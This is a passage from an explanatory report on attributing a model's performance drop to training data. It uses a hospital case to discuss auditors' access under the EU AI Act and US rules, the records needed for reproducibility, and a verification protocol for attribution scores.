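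| Causes ruled out | Server fault: the clinic's 300 cases gave the same predictions on a test server. Update: none between the windows. Wrong units: 50 randomly chosen blood tests matched the laboratory's originals. |
| Subgroup | The new clinic had 90 errors in 300 cases, about 60 more than expected (95% interval 43 to 77). Staff chose this comparison before looking at the errors. |
| Named examples | Live cases: 0412 and 0788 (wrong), 0533 (right). Training records: 20117 and 20342, from a group of 200 hospice patients entered as recovered. Authorized staff can open the files. |
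| Retraining test | Done. Correcting the 200 outcomes lowered the average number of errors from 45 to 25 on 150 clinic patients whom the search had not used. |
| Uncertainty across runs | Five training runs with the original records and five with the corrected ones. The 95% interval for the reduction is 17 to 23 errors. |
| Proposed action | Now: doctors check clinic patients whom the model rates as low-risk (head of ward). Next release: correct the 200 outcomes and retrain (data team). |
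| Expected side effects | Checking 240 patients will take about 20 hours. After retraining, errors on the other 700 live patients rise from 70 to about 73, mostly through false alarms. |

The interval for the drop in performance lets the reader judge whether chance could explain it. The number of missing outcomes shows how much the result could still change. Even if the model was right about all 20 patients with missing outcomes, the error rate would be 15.7%.

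Listing the causes that staff have ruled out helps prevent the wrong repair. Decker and colleagues point out that retraining would not fix a defective sensor. The report also describes how staff checked each cause, so the reader can see the limits of the check. If staff find no wrong units in 50 blood tests, up to about 6% of the clinic's tests could still have them.

The subgroup line gives the excess errors because only those contribute to the drop in performance. It also shows when the staff chose the comparison, since a subgroup found by searching through hundreds would need confirmation on other cases.

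Named examples let a doctor or developer check the claim against the original files. For comparison, the list includes a clinic patient whom the model rated correctly.

The retraining test corrects the records rather than deleting them, which is the change the hospital proposes. It uses different patients from the search to avoid overstating the improvement. The model would have made about 15 errors on 150 ordinary patients, so the remaining 25 errors include about ten that the hospice records do not explain. If nobody has retrained the model, the retraining line should read "not done", and the report should call the 200 records suspected causes.

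The line on uncertainty shows that the improvement is larger than the usual difference between training runs. Its interval does not account for how the clinic's next patients may differ from these, so the hospital should measure the error rate again after the release.

Each proposed action is listed with the person or team responsible, because a finding that nobody has the authority to act on will not help patients. Its side effects are listed too, so that the head of ward can decide whether catching errors before the next release is worth 20 hours of doctors' time, and the other wards know to expect a few more false alarms afterwards.

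## What can auditors require and check?

In its report, the hospital identifies 200 training records and claims that correcting them reduced the model's errors. An auditor might work for a regulator, a customer or the hospital's own board. Before checking the claim, the auditor needs to know what the law requires anyone to produce.

### What EU law asks for

The European Union's AI Act puts most of its duties on providers of high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, and Annex I covers regulated products, such as medical devices. The provisions below matter most when a model's performance has fallen.

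| Provision | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Automatic logs of events over the system's lifetime | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Annex IV | Documentation of training data, tests and later changes | Same dates as Article 12 |
| Article 72 | Collection and analysis of data on performance in use | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 73 | Reports and investigations of serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |
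| Article 74 | Access for authorities to documentation and datasets | 2 August 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the later dates for the rules on logging and documentation but set no new date for Articles 72 to 74. Those articles therefore follow the Act's general date of 2 August 2026, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. A policy tracker, Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, gives the same date for Articles 72 and 73 as they apply to many of the products in Annex I.

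These duties may have little effect before December 2027. The amended Article 111 exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly after that. The article doesn't define a significant change, so it is unclear whether retraining on new data would count. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

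Under the logging rule on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, logs must help to identify risks and support monitoring, but the article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* reports that current logs typically hold inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. It argues that this is insufficient where people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight rather than from a single output. An analyst could match such logs with outcomes to find the failing live cases, but would learn nothing about the training data from them.

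The documentation described on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page covers more of the model's history. A provider has to describe where the training data came from and how people labeled and cleaned them. The provider must also keep signed test reports, state how accurate the system is for particular groups of people, and describe relevant changes over the system's lifetime. An auditor could learn from this documentation that clerks entered the hospital's outcomes by hand, but not which 200 entries were wrong.

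The current text of Article 72 requires providers to systematically collect and analyze performance data after release and throughout a system's life, following a written monitoring plan (European Commission, *Article 72*). The earlier wording required the Commission to adopt an implementing act with a template for the plan and a list of required elements by 2 February 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 72*). The Digital Omnibus changed paragraph 3, which now requires the Commission to issue guidance that includes a template by 2 September 2027. The Commission had proposed dropping the harmonized plan to give businesses more flexibility. A provider of credit-scoring models may receive the template only three months before its documentation duties begin.

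### Serious incidents and investigations

A serious incident leads to, for example, a death, serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights. A drop in accuracy qualifies only if it has such a result, although draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) lists significant drops among the malfunctions to consider. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, reports are generally due within 15 days of the provider or deployer learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights.

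The provider has to report an incident once it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the AI system and the incident. It can establish this link without knowing which data caused the model's error. For example, a hospital could show that a wrong prediction delayed a patient's treatment without knowing why the model made that prediction.

After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, the provider must tell the authorities first. Retraining a separate copy of the model leaves the evidence intact, but replacing the live model to see whether the errors stop, or correcting the only copy of the archive, could destroy it.

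None of these provisions requires a provider to attribute a drop in performance to data points. The duty to investigate comes closest, but it lets the provider choose the method.

Authorities can ask for much of the material needed for attribution. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, they have full access to the training, validation and testing datasets where their task requires it. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and tests based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient. The article does not mention checkpoints, random seeds or the order of the training data.

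The AI Office, which supervises parts of the Act for the whole EU, has additional powers over some systems, including AI in very large online platforms and chatbots from a company that also built the underlying general-purpose model. Under the Digital Omnibus, the Office can order a company to explain its system and keep relevant data and documents, and it can appoint independent auditors. An order to keep records cannot recover checkpoints the company has already deleted.

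### US medical devices and banks

In the United States, the maker of a medical device can ask the FDA to authorize a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes future updates to a model, how the maker will retrain and test it, and the risks involved. The maker can then release updates that follow the plan without a new marketing submission. In September 2025 the agency asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, but the request imposes no duties. A change control plan gives an auditor a record of what an update was supposed to do, which helps when comparing versions, but it does not identify the data behind a later failure.

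In 2011, US supervisors advised banks to compare their models' predictions with actual outcomes, and to document each model well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works and what its limits are. The advice didn't cover attribution to training examples either.

### Records for repeating an attribution

An auditor needs more than a description of the data to repeat an attribution. The last column of this table is a rough judgment based on what a developer needs to run and update a model.

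| Record | What can go wrong without it | Usually kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version of the training data | The auditor analyzes data that someone has since changed | Current version usually, older ones less often |
| Data order and random seeds | Retraining produces a different model | Only if the developer planned for repetition |
| Checkpoints and optimizer state | The auditor cannot follow the training run | Final model yes, early checkpoints less often |
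| Code, settings and software versions | The same data lead to different results | Code usually, the full software setup less often |
| Live cases with outcomes | The auditor cannot recalculate the loss | Inputs and predictions often, outcomes less often |
| Target quantity | The auditor ranks the examples by a different number | Only if the analyst wrote it down |

The data version matters most for the hospital. In its retraining test, correcting the records lowered the average from 45 errors to 25. If the staff correct the archive without saving the old version, an auditor who then trains on the supposedly original data will also get about 25 errors, and may conclude that the 200 records made no difference.

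The hospital can guard against this by saving a copy of the archive whenever it trains a model and giving the auditor a hash (a short code computed from the copy). If the copy later changes, its hash will no longer match. A matching hash doesn't prove that the hospital trained the model on that copy, which the auditor can check only by retraining. Privacy law may also require the hospital to erase a patient's record, which would make it impossible to repeat the training exactly.

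An auditor can repeat the training with the original seeds and data order to test whether the hospital did what it reported. The results should match except for small rounding differences between processors. The auditor can also train with new seeds to test whether the finding holds beyond the hospital's own runs. If five new runs with each version of the records give an average reduction of 3 errors instead of 20, the original result was probably due to chance or selection, even if every reported number was correct.

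The auditor should also ask which analyses the hospital ran but left out. An analyst who tries ten target quantities and reports only the one with the clearest apparent cause can produce a repeatable but misleading report. This is easier to detect if the analyst records the target quantity and the comparison in a dated note before starting the analysis.

Keeping these records takes more planning than money. With the AdamW optimizer, a checkpoint from which training can resume stores about three numbers per parameter. At four bytes per number, that comes to 84 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model, or 8.4 terabytes for 100 checkpoints. Smaller records are easier to overlook. For example, BehaviorTrace's training logs lacked the full text of the model's responses.

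### Checking scores with limited computing power

An auditor with all the records may still not be able to afford the training runs. Trusting the provider's scores is risky, because research has shown that interested parties can manipulate attribution scores. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) proposes a procedure in which a party with a lot of computing power, the prover, convinces a party with little, the verifier, that a set of scores is close to the best possible. In an audit, the provider would be the prover and the auditor would be the verifier.

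Let xᵢ be 1 if training example i is in the training set and −1 if it is not, and let f(x) be the target quantity after training on that set. The scores aᵢ predict this quantity by addition, and their error is the average squared gap over random subsets of the data:

error(a) = E[(f(x) − Σ aᵢxᵢ)²].

The auditor could estimate this error by training models on a modest number of random subsets, however large the dataset. But the result would be hard to interpret because, as Karchmer and colleagues point out, an error of 0.22 means little if other scores would have had an error of 0.022.

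For example, suppose two training records contain the same mistake. The live loss is 4 if the model trains on either or both, and 0 if it trains on neither. The best additive prediction is 3 + x₁ + x₂, where 3 is the average loss over the four combinations. The table compares this prediction with one that uses scores half as large.

| Records in the training set | Actual loss | Best scores | Halved scores |
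|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| First only | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Second only | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average squared error | | 1 | 1.5 |

An auditor who measures an error of 1.5 needs to know that the lowest possible error is 1. A method from Saunshi and colleagues (2022) estimates this minimum without finding the best scores. It trains models on pairs of overlapping subsets. The second subset keeps each choice from the first, in or out, with probability ρ, and otherwise draws it again. The average product of the two results is

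B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + …

B₀ is the square of the average result, B₁ comes from effects that add up, and the later terms come from interactions between examples. For the two duplicated records, the sum is 9 + 2ρ + ρ². The auditor can separate the terms by measuring the product at several values of ρ. The interaction terms add up to 1, which is the error that no set of additive scores can remove.

If ε is the largest gap between the two errors that the auditor will accept, this method needs a number of training runs proportional to 1/ε³. Karchmer and colleagues have the prover do most of them:

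1. The auditor draws random subsets of the training data, chooses a random seed for each, and secretly marks some for checking.
2. The provider trains a model on every subset, then returns the models together with its attribution scores.
3. The auditor retrains the marked models, and stops if any of them differs from the provider's version.
4. The auditor uses the models to estimate the error of the scores and the lowest possible error, and accepts the scores if the two are within ε.

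If the provider had faked 1% of the models, 300 random checks would miss all the fakes about 5% of the time. Karchmer and colleagues prove that fewer fakes than that cannot distort the estimate much. If both sides follow the procedure, the auditor accepts near-best scores with probability at least 1 − δ. If the provider cheats, the auditor accepts bad scores with probability at most δ, even if the provider has unlimited computing power.

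The number of training runs the auditor must do grows in proportion to log(1/δ)/ε², regardless of the number of training examples. Leaving out constant factors, which could be large, an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05 give about 300 runs. These would take 15 minutes for a credit model that trains in three seconds, but 300 runs is far too many for a large language model. Checking scores for many live cases at once adds relatively few runs, because the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases.

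General cryptographic methods can prove that a provider ran the calculation it promised. Karchmer and colleagues object that these methods require a lot of computation from the provider and cannot show that the resulting scores are good.

### Limits of the guarantee

The procedure still requires access. Both sides must agree on the training set, the model's architecture and the training objective, and the auditor must be able to reproduce a model closely enough to recognize it. An honest provider that computed its scores with influence functions may also fail, because those scores can be too far from the best ones. Karchmer and colleagues suggest allowing for this when choosing ε.

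Scores that pass the check can also be unreliable for single records. In the table, the best scores predict that removing one of the two records would lower the loss by 2, but the actual effect is zero.

The procedure is also a poor way to check the hospital's claim. Suppose that removing the 200 hospice records would reduce the clinic's errors from 90 to 50 in 300 cases, that each record contributes equally and independently, and that each appears in half the subsets. If the submitted scores wrongly gave each of these records a zero, the average squared error would rise by only about 0.00002. An ε small enough to detect this increase would require around six billion training runs.

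A claim about a named group is much easier to test directly. The auditor can choose ten new seeds after the hospital has named the records. The hospital then trains five models on the original data and five on the corrected data, and the auditor repeats a few of the runs. If five of the ten models were fake, repeating three randomly chosen runs would miss all five about 8% of the time. The auditor can also have the hospital leave out 200 other records chosen at random, to see how much the errors vary when a random group of that size is missing.

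An auditor who can't train models can still compare the named records with the patients' files, and run the hospital's original and corrected models on live cases that the auditor selects. These checks can establish that the records were wrong and that the corrected model does better, but not that the corrections caused the improvement, because the hospital may have changed something else.

### Whether the law should require attributions

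One argument for requiring influence analysis is that monitoring can show that a model has become worse without showing what to repair. Deployers often cannot find the cause themselves, because the provider holds the training data and may have little reason to search it for mistakes. A legal duty would also give providers a reason to save data versions and checkpoints before anything goes wrong. That may be its greatest benefit, since investigators cannot recover these records once they are deleted.

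A rule that requires a list of harmful data points will produce one even when no data points are to blame. The influence formula makes some training examples look harmful even if every record is correct, for instance when the model had too few examples of frail patients. A list of bad ratings would not have revealed the apparent imbalance between rewards in GPT-4o, and removing the top-ranked preference pairs did not fix OLMo 3's sycophancy.

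People can also trust a precise-looking score too much. A hospital might end a supplier's contract or discipline a clerk because of a ranking that would change with another target quantity or another training run. The published accuracy tests give little reason to trust such a ranking, because they did not cover predictions on live cases after a real population shift.

These objections are serious for rankings but much weaker for retraining tests, which measure the effect of changing the data. Requiring the records and the test would therefore make more sense than requiring scores. A provider would state which data it suspects, retrain with and without that data, measure the result on cases that the search did not use, and report failures as well as successes. "No responsible data found" and "too few examples of this kind" would have to be acceptable answers, or providers would have an incentive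 to name some data as the cause anyway.

How much computation such a duty requires depends on the model. For a small credit or hospital model, ten training runs may take minutes. For a large language model, a regulator could reasonably ask for a test of the latest update, but not for retraining from scratch. Where no test is feasible, the provider could still submit a ranking if it labels the ranking as a suspicion.

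The European Commission could recommend all of this without a new law, in the monitoring template due in September 2027. But the template will now be guidance rather than an implementing act, so a provider could decline to follow it.
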